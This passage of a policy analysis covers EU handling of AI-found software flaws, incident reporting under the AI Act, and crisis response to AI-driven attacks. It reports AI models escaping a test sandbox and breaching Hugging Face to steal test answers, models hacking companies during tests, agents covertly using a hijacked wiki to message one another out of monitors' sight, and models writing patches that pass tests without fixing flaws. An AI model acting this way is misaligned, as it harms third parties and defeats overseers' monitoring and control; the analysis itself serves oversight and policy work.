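For a hospital, the database would be most valuable if it could be matched automatically against a list of the hospital's software. Staff could then see which five of the week's five hundred new patches matter to them. The European Commission wants ENISA to adapt the database and the platform to AI-assisted discovery and to connect them better with national and global databases. Speed and accuracy matter more than European ownership. Every flaw in Ruohonen's sample had a CVE number anyway, and the CVE system is run mainly by MITRE, an American non-profit.

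### Which proposals would speed up repairs?

The Action Plan calls for member states to revise their disclosure policies to account for attackers also having AI. The NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together national governments, the Commission and ENISA, is to update its guidance, and the EU will review the international standards these policies are based on. The plan does not specify what the new rules should be.

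The people who send reports in bulk should act first. Anyone who uses a powerful model to find flaws can reasonably be expected to check each one, remove duplicates, include a test that demonstrates the problem and agree with the maintainer on how many reports to send each week. GitHub and Microsoft have shown that this kind of filtering is possible. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which the two companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. That is about 16 per project, which a small team can work through.

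The length of an embargo should also depend on how dangerous the flaw is. A policy might allow 30 days for a serious flaw in software exposed to the internet and 180 days for a minor one. The short deadline would be hard on volunteers, but other people with similar models may find a serious flaw within weeks. If no patch is ready in time, the coordinating CSIRT could publish advice on how to block an attack and keep the technical details secret for longer.

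Even when reports improve, someone still has to act on them. To help with this, the Commission plans a Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign, with a first pilot due in the last quarter of 2026. ENISA is to identify open-source components that critical services depend on and match their maintainers with voluntary sponsors, such as governments, manufacturers or power companies. A sponsor could lend skilled people or provide AI models and tools. ENISA will also catalogue AI services that help with repairs.

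The campaign is probably the most useful of these proposals because it helps the people with the longest queues. But it relies on goodwill, and the plan's description of it mentions no budget. If one sponsored engineer could repair three flaws a week, closing the gap of 200 a week in the earlier example would take about 67 engineers. That is a lot for a pilot, but not for all the governments and large companies in Europe that use the software for free.

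Sponsors should offer people's time before they offer more scanning, because a maintainer with 80 open reports does not need a tool that finds another 80. The pilot should measure how many repairs maintainers accept and how many users install them. The Commission plans to use the results to design a more permanent scheme, the Open Source Maintenance Instrument.

The Commission also plans a Grand Challenge to develop an AI system that helps security teams through the whole repair process. The challenge will bring together companies, researchers, open-source communities and operators of critical services, and test promising systems in realistic conditions. Repair is a good subject for public research money because current models repair difficult flaws much less reliably than they find them.

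*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested how well two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could patch six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. The study varied the instructions and how much the models could check and improve their own work. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but not others, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause.

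Six hard cases are weak evidence of how well models handle routine repairs, and newer models may do better. CERT-EU notes that Google DeepMind's CodeMender system has contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. But the failures Mierczuk and colleagues describe are dangerous because a patch that passes its tests looks finished, so the hospital would install it and stop worrying about the flaw.

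The Grand Challenge should therefore judge systems on more than the number of patches they produce. Organisers could have independent testers attack each repaired program, ask maintainers whether they would accept the patch, and check six months later whether it is still in place. The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA in August 2025, gives some idea of what competition can achieve. Seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code in four hours, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

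Another option is a clearing house, a body that collects findings from many sources, merges the duplicates and sends each maintainer one ranked list. The United States already has shared services for flaws that are public: MITRE's CVE catalogue, a national database with further details, and a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using. A clearing house would handle flaws earlier, while they were still secret. It could spare a maintainer from hearing about the same flaw from Anthropic, OpenAI and three researchers in one week. But it would have to hold a lot of information that criminals would want.

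### Would a store of unpatched flaws attract thieves?

This worry already applies to the reporting platform. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls a constantly updated register of exploited and often unpatched flaws "an extraordinary target". The danger is real, since attackers disrupted the Commission's own systems in October. Until the patch came out, a thief who read the report from Ghent could attack every other hospital that uses the program.

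The damage would be limited, however, because the platform is meant mainly for flaws that at least one attacker already knows, and the first reports need only general information about them. An early warning that attackers are bypassing a permission check is less useful to a thief than a working exploit, although with a good model even a hint about where to look can save a lot of time. The Act also requires ENISA and the CSIRTs to restrict information about flaws that have no remedy to people who need it.

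The rules on delay offer limited protection because they stop a report from spreading to more CSIRTs, but the first CSIRT already has it and ENISA usually does too. Companies should therefore leave exploit code out of their reports unless a CSIRT needs it to protect someone. ENISA could also separate the technical details from the rest of each report, encrypt them with keys held elsewhere, record everyone who opens them and delete what it no longer needs. Outside testers should regularly attack the platform with the strongest AI models available.

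Intelligence services are a harder problem because some of them work for the governments that receive the reports. Articles 14 to 17 of the Act, which govern reporting, do not explicitly ban a CSIRT from passing a report to its own country's intelligence service. The service could then use the flaw abroad while the company was still working on a patch. Companies that suspect this will write vaguer reports, and foreign companies may be especially wary. Member states could reduce the suspicion by promising not to use the reports for attacks and letting an independent body check the records of who has accessed them. The EU probably could not force them to do this, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state.

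A clearing house for all AI discoveries would be a much richer target, because most of the flaws it listed would be unknown to attackers. But such collections exist even without a clearing house. In early November, Anthropic had more than 30,000 findings that were not in its public ledger. Many may be false or minor, but a thief could use a model to sort them. The EU should therefore ask how AI developers protect their lists of flaws as well as their models.

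If the EU does want a clearing house, it should begin with one that stores as little as possible. Finders could register the name of the program and the part of the code with the problem, and keep the full report themselves. When two entries appear to match, the clearing house would put the finders in touch and let one of them contact the maintainer. This system would miss some duplicates, and even a short entry would tell a thief where to search. But a thief who stole the list would still have to find each flaw and write an exploit for it.

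## What must developers tell regulators when a model causes an incident?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and those that signed the Code of Practice have between two and fifteen days to do so. The rules work best when a model on sale in the EU does obvious damage. The best-known incidents of 2026 were harder to classify, because they began in tests or did no measurable harm. In two of the three main cases, outsiders made the incident public before the developer did.

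### What counts as a serious incident?

Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers four kinds of harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't list breaking into a computer. Stealing patients' files from a hospital would probably count, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, but a model that only looked around the hospital's network and left might not have caused a serious incident.

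The Code fills part of this gap by adding a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. Its text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets these deadlines:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
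| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The time limit for reporting runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, without proof. But the Code does not explain when a breach is "serious". Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the Code leaves open.

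Only the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks. Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no fixed deadline and must only avoid "undue delay". Some accounts list only the deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days in Article 73 of the Act, but that article covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, and requires reports to go to national authorities.

The two-day deadline may also apply less often than it seems to. If a hospital restores its systems from backups after a week, the disruption was serious but arguably reversible. The developer could then treat the attack as a cybersecurity breach and take five days to report it.

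The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It must also say what the developer has done and what the developer recommends that the authorities do. A full analysis of the cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, can come later. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

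Suppose a developer learns on Monday 1 March that its model has broken into the hospital. The first report is due by Saturday 6 March, and an update is due by 3 April if the problem is still unresolved. If the developer resolves it on 1 May, the final report is due by 30 June.

Five days is too long to wait for a first warning, though it is reasonable for a careful account. The strongest models can break into a network within a day, so a second hospital with the same flaw could lose its files before regulators receive the report about the first. Developers should send a short warning within 24 hours, as software makers already must when attackers exploit a flaw in their products.

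### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' cyber abilities in an environment with limited internet access. The models spent a lot of computing power looking for a way onto the open internet, according to a company statement that DW quotes. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that two models escaped through a zero-day vulnerability in another company's software. They then broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to the test.

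Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The OECD's AI-written summary, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), reports that the models also breached four other platforms.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and told the police, but did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI identified its models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It is unclear when OpenAI first knew. If it learned of its models' involvement only after Hugging Face's announcement, a report by 21 July would have met the Code's deadline, but the report was due sooner if OpenAI's own monitoring had revealed the escape earlier.

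Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI informed them before it disclosed the incident publicly. Euractiv reported that the company had notified the EU under the AI Act. But Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts can be true, because the Commission does not have to pass a confidential report on to Parliament.

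Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, replies that one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a product available in Europe. OpenAI says the other, an unreleased internal model, was chiefly responsible.

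The Alliance has the better argument if Sol was already on sale in the EU when the test took place, since the exemption covers only testing before release. A developer should have to report what a commercial model did even if an unreleased model did more. But if the internal model had acted alone, Küsters would probably be right.

### Anthropic's intrusions during tests

On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports that the company had told the Commission before the announcement. Anthropic's September assessment also covers a fourth incident. The company had told the models, one of which was Mythos 5, that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

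These cases fit the Code's category of cyberattacks more clearly than they meet its standard of seriousness. The models entered systems without the owners' consent, which would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. Whether the breaches were "serious" would depend partly on how much harm they did. The press reports also leave out when Anthropic discovered each intrusion, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met a five-day deadline.

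The duty may not have applied to Mythos 5, because Anthropic had shared it only with selected users. The company could also claim the research exemption because it had arranged a simulation, but the Commission could answer that attacks on real companies are tests in real-world conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover. Neither argument is obviously wrong, so a company would find it hard to decide within five days whether it had to report.

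### The German wiki

OpenAI agents also took over an abandoned German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that outside researchers found the agents after all existing monitoring had missed them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had behaved in ways their developer did not intend. Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership had known about it weeks earlier.

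OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this but would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether there was undue delay. He said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about what they will do next.

The duty to report is weakest in this case. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI and the Commission have not said publicly whether the agents ran on a model that was on the EU market. Yet regulators would want to know that agents had coordinated in secret for two months, probably more than they would want to know about many small data thefts. The Code should require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, even if it does no damage.

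The three cases also happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had already applied for a year. The Commission could most easily defend a fine for late reporting if a company had still not reported an incident after 2 August. That could matter in the wiki case, depending on when the report arrived.

### What the Commission asked in October

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from both companies. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

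The first question suggests that the reporting rules have not worked as intended. If they had, the AI Office would already have known how many serious incidents there were. Members of the Scientific Panel have told Virkkunen of concerns that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. A case outside the EU supports these concerns. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September.

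OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission, which is assessing their answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. So far the Commission has not opened proceedings or found that either company broke the law.

Bloomberg's sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. It would then not have to prove that either company reported late, but it would still have to show that the exemption for research doesn't apply. Even an unsuccessful case could be useful if the Court of Justice decided how far that exemption goes.

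### One attack, several reports

The authorities may also receive several partial accounts of the same attack. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and enters the hospital's server through the broken check in the file-transfer program from Ghent. It copies patients' files, then breaks into a bank that uses the same program and copies files there.

| Who reports | Law | Who receives the report | First deadline |
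|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | AI Act and Code | AI Office | 5 days after learning of its model's involvement |
| Software maker in Ghent | Cyber Resilience Act | Belgian CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours |
| Hospital | NIS2 | National CSIRT or supervisor | 24 hours |
| Bank | DORA | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it |
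| Hospital and bank | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Data protection authority | 72 hours |

The hospital and the bank may also have to warn the people whose data the agent copied. The company in Ghent must report flaws that a "malicious actor" has exploited, but an escaped test agent may not count as one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The company in Ghent should report anyway, because its other customers are just as exposed whatever the intruder intended.

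Separate reports take up the hospital's time when its staff have little to spare, and they make it harder to see what happened. On the first day, the hospital knows only that someone got in, and the developer may not yet know which systems its agent reached. The AI Office might therefore read about an escaped agent while a CSIRT investigates an unknown intruder. A shared reference number on every report would help, but someone must first notice that the reports describe the same event.

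The Commission's draft guidance would reduce what some providers of high-risk AI systems must report under the AI Act. In sectors that already have equivalent rules, such as critical infrastructure (under NIS2) and financial services, they would have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. But A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it would not change what OpenAI or Anthropic has to report.

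In November 2025, the Commission proposed a broader remedy, a single entry point for incident reports, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. ENISA would run the portal, building on its platform for software makers. The hospital would file one report, and the portal would pass the relevant parts to the CSIRT and the data protection authority. The proposal covers reports under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR, along with EU rules on electronic identity and on the resilience of critical services. It would also raise the threshold for reporting a data breach and extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

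Parliament and the member states do not appear to have adopted the proposal yet. Once they do, ENISA would have about 18 months to get the portal ready, so companies probably can't use it before 2028. The proposal also leaves out incident reports under the AI Act, so the developer would still report to the AI Office separately. Adding those reports would let one system match the developer's account with the hospital's, but it would also put more sensitive information in one place. The AI Office should therefore receive the full details directly, and the portal should hold only the information needed to match the reports.

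### What else should developers and authorities share?

The AI Office can learn from incidents that almost happened. Suppose an escaped agent finds the hospital's login page, tries a few passwords and gives up. The Code calls this a near miss, but developers have to include near misses in their reports only when they have detected a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident. If no serious incident follows, the Code does not require a report. A short quarterly list would be enough for most near misses, but when an agent escapes from a test environment, developers should report it within days.

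Developers also see people preparing attacks. If someone asks a model for an exploit against the program from Ghent, the developer can close the account, but that person may move to another company's model an hour later. The developer should therefore tell the CSIRT which program the person asked about, what method they tried and which servers they used. The report would rarely need to include the user's name. Developers would have to be selective, because reports of thousands of blocked requests a day would overwhelm the CSIRTs, as AI-generated reports have overwhelmed open-source maintainers.

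Signatories of the Code already have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The AI Office could combine these estimates into a public warning, for example that a model able to break into well-defended networks is likely within three months. The warning would not have to name the developer or reveal its launch date. The hospital could then isolate its old scanner sooner.

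Authorities should also share information with developers. A CSIRT that investigates the break-in at the hospital may recover part of the exploit and learn when the attacker used it. OpenAI or Anthropic could then search its records for an account that produced similar code, which the CSIRT cannot do. Only a few companies run the strongest closed models, so each could have one contact available at night and at weekends. Sharing would not help if the attacker ran an open-weight model on private machines, and some police investigations will be too sensitive to share.

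These arrangements all rely on developers noticing problems and being willing to report them. The AI Office has therefore also launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, as Mätzler notes. Employees can use the whistleblower tool confidentially, and the Commission can interview staff during an investigation, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

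The Code lists not retaliating against staff who inform the authorities as one example of a healthy company culture. This is weak protection for someone who may lose their job. The experts who led the drafting of this part of the Code said so when they published it, and asked for a dedicated channel that would give whistleblowers the same rights they have when they report to national authorities.

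### Does candour invite fines?

A developer that reports an incident gives the AI Office evidence that could lead to a fine. It may also face legal trouble outside the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that in October the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

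A company can be fined for an incident it reports, and also for one it hides if someone finds out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company thinks reporting a near miss carries a 10% chance of a €50 million fine, while hiding it carries a 5% chance of discovery and an €80 million fine. Reporting then costs €5 million on average, and hiding costs €4 million. A lawyer who makes a similar guess will advise silence. The Commission can change this result by finding more hidden incidents or by making it safer to report them.

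Developers who report an incident currently have modest protections. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office must keep the contents confidential under Article 78 of the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether the first assurance will hold in practice. The statement does not prevent the Commission from opening an investigation on the basis of a report, and a voluntary European code cannot bind an American court.

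Too much secrecy would also be harmful. After the July attack, Hugging Face published a detailed account while OpenAI offered seven bullet points, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the hack for others in the industry to study. Defenders had reason to want these details, because an agent that gets through one company's defences may get through another's in the same way.

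The AI Office could publish a short summary of each serious incident within 30 days, stating what the model did, what kind of organisation it affected and what the developer has changed. It must withhold some details at first, especially if the model used a flaw that still has no patch, but it could release the technical details once a patch is available. It should also publish the dates on which the developer learned of the incident and reported it. Those dates would not help a hacker, and the public needs them to tell whether the reporting rules work.

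Protecting developers who report incidents would address their fear of fines more directly. EU law already offers some protection under NIS2, where an organisation such as a hospital does not increase its liability merely by reporting an incident. Germany goes further for data breaches, where authorities can use a company's own notification to fine it only if the company agrees. The Commission could similarly promise not to use a prompt and complete report of an AI incident as evidence against the developer that sent it.

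The protection should cover the report but still let regulators investigate the developer's conduct. Otherwise a careless developer could avoid penalties for poor containment by writing to the AI Office every time an agent escaped. The Commission could still demand logs, test the model and fine the developer for any violations this revealed, and victims could still sue. A developer that reported late, left out important facts or deleted records would lose the protection.

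Developers who report near misses need stronger protection, because nobody has been harmed and the authorities may otherwise never hear of them. Europe could copy American aviation, where pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but accidents and crimes do not qualify. ENISA could collect the reports in Europe, since it does not supervise AI developers. It would remove the company's name from each report and pass the lessons on to the AI Office, the CSIRTs and the other developers.

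Removing the developer's name from an incident report may not hide who the developer is, because there are so few frontier developers. An official who reads about agents that took over a wiki can probably guess whose they were. The Commission would have to promise not to open a case based on such a report alone, and developers would believe this promise only after several reports had led to no fines.

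## How would the EU respond to a large AI-driven attack?

Member states would handle most of the response, while the EU would help them share information and lend them contracted experts. These arrangements suit an attack that takes days to spread, but the strongest models can take over a small network in less than a day. Attackers could therefore do much of their damage before officials in different countries realise they face the same attack. The EU's crisis plan also predates the Claude Mythos Preview announcement by ten months, and its table of main actors leaves out the AI Office.

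### Who does what

The EU's response plan is the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), or Cyber Blueprint. It is not legally binding, but according to the European Commission's proposal for it, *Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025), a recommendation of this kind signals governments' commitment.

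A hospital that finds an intruder in its network has to rely on its own staff at first. They disconnect machines, try to work out how the intruder got in and check whether the backups still work. The hospital also reports the intrusion to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which can help with the investigation.

The CSIRT can warn its counterparts through the CSIRTs network, which links the national teams and CERT-EU. Members compare technical evidence, such as malicious code or the addresses an attack came from. The Blueprint encourages them to report significant incidents through the network. NIS2 requires a CSIRT to inform other affected countries, but it can do so only if it knows that other countries are affected.

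EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, brings together the officials who manage cyber crises in each country. They deal mainly with an attack's effects, such as hospitals that have stopped taking patients. They propose ways to limit the damage and brief ministers. The CSIRTs network advises them on whether an incident is "large-scale", meaning it exceeds one country's ability to respond or significantly affects at least two.

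Ministers and ambassadors coordinate through the Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). In its lighter mode, governments and EU bodies exchange reports. In full mode, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency also calls round-table meetings to agree on a response.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Disconnect a hospital's systems | The hospital, unless a national authority orders it |
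| Activate the CSIRTs network or EU-CyCLONe | Each network for itself |
| Ask for contracted responders | The member state, or CERT-EU for the EU's own institutions |
| Activate full political coordination | The Council presidency, after consulting the affected countries, the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief |
| Warn the public | Each member state |
| Suspend an attacker's AI account | The model's developer |

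Under the Blueprint, no EU body can order a hospital to switch off its network, make a government accept help or take over a national response. The Commission's power to restrict a model applies to the developer, and using it would not remove an intruder from a hospital's network. It makes sense to leave these decisions to national authorities, because they know their own hospitals and answer to the people who use them. But an attack on ten countries would then require ten sets of decisions.

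### The Cybersecurity Reserve

The Commission has overall responsibility for the Cybersecurity Reserve of private security firms and has asked ENISA to run it, with €36 million over three years. The Blueprint's target is for responders to start work within 24 hours of a request.

If a team of five cost €10,000 a day, a figure invented for illustration, €12 million a year would pay for 1,200 days of work by such teams. Sending one team to each of 40 hospitals for two weeks would take 560 of those days, or almost half the year's budget. Finding 40 available teams on the same weekend would be harder than paying them, because the firms' private customers would also need help. In a large attack, the Reserve would probably do more good by strengthening a few national CSIRTs than by trying to reach every hospital.

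The European Commission's Action Plan strongly encourages member states to convert Reserve services into vulnerability scanning, automated attack tests and risk monitoring. This is a good use of money that would otherwise buy nothing, since a hospital that fixes a flaw in time doesn't need responders. But a government that converts its services too early in the year may be short of help during a large attack.

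### A weekend attack, hour by hour

The attack below and its timings are invented, though its pace roughly follows GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on the Zero Energy range. A criminal group discovers the broken check in the file-transfer program from Ghent. Starting at 22:00 on a Friday, it sends AI agents against 60 hospitals and 12 energy companies in Belgium, Germany and Portugal.

| Time | The attack | The response | What responders do not know |
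|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 22:00 | Agents enter the file-transfer servers | None | That an attack has begun |
| Saturday 01:00 | Agents copy files and look for passwords | An alarm sounds at one Belgian hospital, and a technician asks a manager for permission to disconnect the server | Whether the alarm is real |
| Saturday 02:30 | Agents have reached other machines in the hospital | The manager agrees, and the technician disconnects the server | That the intruder is still inside |
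| Saturday 05:00 | Agents keep working in the 71 other networks | The hospital calls the Belgian CSIRT | How the intruder got in |
| Saturday 10:00 | Agents gain more control | The CSIRT finds the flaw, tells the company in Ghent and warns the CSIRTs network | How many organisations are affected |
| Saturday 13:00 | The first hospitals lose control of their whole networks | German and Portuguese teams confirm the same attack, and EU-CyCLONe activates | Who is attacking, and with which model |
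| Saturday 15:00 | The criminals lock files, and hospitals turn ambulances away | Belgium and Portugal request help from the Reserve | Which hospitals have working backups |
| Saturday 20:00 | The criminals demand money | The Council presidency starts information sharing through the IPCR | Whether a foreign state is involved |
| Sunday 12:00 | Agents attack organisations that have not disconnected their servers | The company in Ghent releases a patch | Who has installed it |
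| Sunday 15:00 | Hospitals are still offline | The first Reserve teams start work | Whether the agents left other ways in |

The electricity stays on in this version because the energy companies keep the systems that run their plants separate from their office networks. A company that connected the two would be in much more danger.

The manager takes 90 minutes to approve disconnecting the server. The delay is understandable, because it is one in the morning, disconnecting the server would also stop other hospitals from sending urgent documents, and the alarm could be false. But during those 90 minutes the agents move to other machines, so disconnecting the server no longer removes them.

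Recognising that many alarms belong to one attack takes longer. The Belgian CSIRT's warning at 10:00 gives the other organisations three hours before the first networks fall. A warning at 02:30 would have given them more than ten. The CSIRT could hardly alert three countries at night over a single alarm, but it would have good reason to if hospitals in two cities had recorded the same strange request to the same program.

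Software could make that comparison within minutes. The EU already has a suitable place for it in the Cross-Border Cyber Hubs, through which groups of at least three member states pool threat data. Hospitals would have to send technical alerts automatically, with patients' details removed, and many would need help setting this up.

Investigators can struggle to tell whether two incidents are connected. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) describes a suspected attack in early November in which refrigerators warmed up at dozens of Belgian supermarkets. Hundreds of French supermarkets had reported similar attacks in October. Nobody has confirmed a link or conclusively established what caused the Belgian failures. If one group was responsible for both, the two countries may have faced a large-scale incident without knowing it.

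Responders also need a safe way to talk, because intruders may be reading the hospitals' email. Under the Blueprint, the Commission should propose a common set of secure communication tools by the end of 2026, and the Council and the two networks should agree on it by the end of 2027. Until then, a printed list of phone numbers would be a cheap precaution.

### How fast have EU institutions been?

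The Commission's own systems have had three publicly known incidents in 2026. It responded fastest in January, when attackers may have obtained some staff members' contact details from a system that manages mobile devices. The Commission contained the incident and cleaned the system within nine hours, according to Insurance Journal's *EU Discloses January Cyberattack That Exposed Some Staff Data* (2026). Nine hours is fast for people, but in the invented attack, a nine-hour response that started with the first alarm at 01:00 on Saturday would end at 10:00.

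In March, attackers used one compromised account to access part of the cloud service behind many EU websites. CERT-EU found that the stolen data might concern 42 of the Commission's internal clients and at least 29 other EU bodies. All the websites stayed online, so a count of failed services would have missed most of the organisations at risk.

The October attack on the Commission was the first AI-based attack the EU had publicly reported, according to *The European Commission was targeted in an AI-assisted cyberattack* (Comak, 2026). *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the attack on 26 October, four days after detecting it. The Commission's highest internal crisis body reportedly held an urgent meeting only in early November. Commissioners received a briefing on 18 November, and the public learned of the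 attack the next day. A spokesman still could not confirm that it was over.

The response was probably faster than it looks from these dates. Technicians can take applications offline long before a board meets, and CERT-EU can warn other response teams privately. The spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had a fair reason to say little, since describing the countermeasures could have helped the attackers get round them. But crisis managers who waited four days for confirmation before acting would be far too late for an attack like the one in the table.

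### What should a plan for AI-driven attacks add?

In the invented attack, the Belgian CSIRT finds on Saturday afternoon that the agents have been sending requests to a commercial AI service. The service's developer could look up the account and see which other organisations it had targeted. That might be the quickest way to find all 72 victims, but the developer would need staff available to respond at the weekend.

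Each developer's night and weekend contact should therefore be an engineer who can search records and suspend accounts. Criminals might pose as a CSIRT to find out what investigators know, so the engineer also needs a way to check who is calling. ENISA already helps EU-CyCLONe keep a list of national crisis managers up to date, and could help here by adding the developers' contacts and sharing the list with developers and authorities.

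The engineer would first need to preserve the account's records, including its requests, the model's answers, the times and the network addresses, because routine deletion could destroy them within days or weeks. Preserving records is less intrusive than handing them over, so a request from a CSIRT should be enough to start it. The developer could tell the CSIRT at once which organisations were in danger, but wait for a legal order before giving anyone the full conversations.

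EU rules on electronic evidence, which began to apply in August 2026, let judicial authorities order online services to preserve data for 60 days and, in an emergency, to hand it over within eight hours. But it is unclear whether every AI developer counts as such a service, and a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) cannot issue these orders itself.

Suspending the account stops its agents but also warns the criminals, who may switch to another model, so police sometimes prefer to watch a suspect for longer. When hospitals are losing control of their networks, the developer should suspend the account immediately and tell other developers what to look for. It should also check whether the criminals stole the login from an innocent customer. If that customer is a hospital using the model for its own defence, it will need a new login quickly.

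Developers have done some of this without a European plan. Csernatoni and Pawlak write that China-linked groups used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025. Anthropic said at the time that it banned the accounts as it identified them, over about ten days, and notified affected organisations. This helped against a long spying campaign, but a ten-day investigation would be too slow to stop an attack that reaches its goal overnight.

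The AI Office should be part of the plan too, because it knows the developers and can demand information from them. A rota of on-call officials would be enough, since staffing one desk around the clock takes about five people, too many for a safety unit of about 40. CSIRTs should contact the developer directly and inform the AI Office at the same time, so that nobody has to wait for an official to pass on a message. The Blueprint asks EU-CyCLONe to draw diagrams of how information should flow in a crisis and to update them when necessary. Adding the AI Office and the developers to these diagrams would not require a new agreement between governments.

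Responders may also need a stronger model than they normally use. It could search the records of 72 organisations for traces of the intruders and check whether the patch from Ghent blocks every way to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's usual two-week review of security firms would be too slow during an attack. Developers should vet the CSIRTs and the Reserve's firms in advance and give them extra access for, say, seven days when EU-CyCLONe activates. Each team should also keep an open-weight model ready in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

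The developer can do much less if the attackers are not using its service.

| What the attackers use | What the developer can do | What responders should do |
|---|---|---|
| An account with the developer | Preserve records, suspend the account and identify other victims | Send the developer the times and addresses of the attack |
| An open-weight model at a cloud company | Explain how the model usually behaves | Ask the cloud company to preserve records and suspend the customer |
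| An open-weight model on their own machines | Explain how the model usually behaves | Rely on blocking, isolation and patches |
| A stolen closed model | Confirm the theft and give defenders access to the same model | Assume the model has no safeguards and that nobody can switch it off |

Responders often won't know which row applies. They should not spend Saturday trying to find out, because the hospitals have to disconnect the same server in every case. One person can call the developers while the others work on containment.

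The European Commission has so far asked ENISA to "explore ways" to help AI providers share information about threats. That work could produce the contact list and a standard request to preserve records within a few months. The Commission should press for both before it negotiates anything more ambitious.

### How much should software decide by itself?

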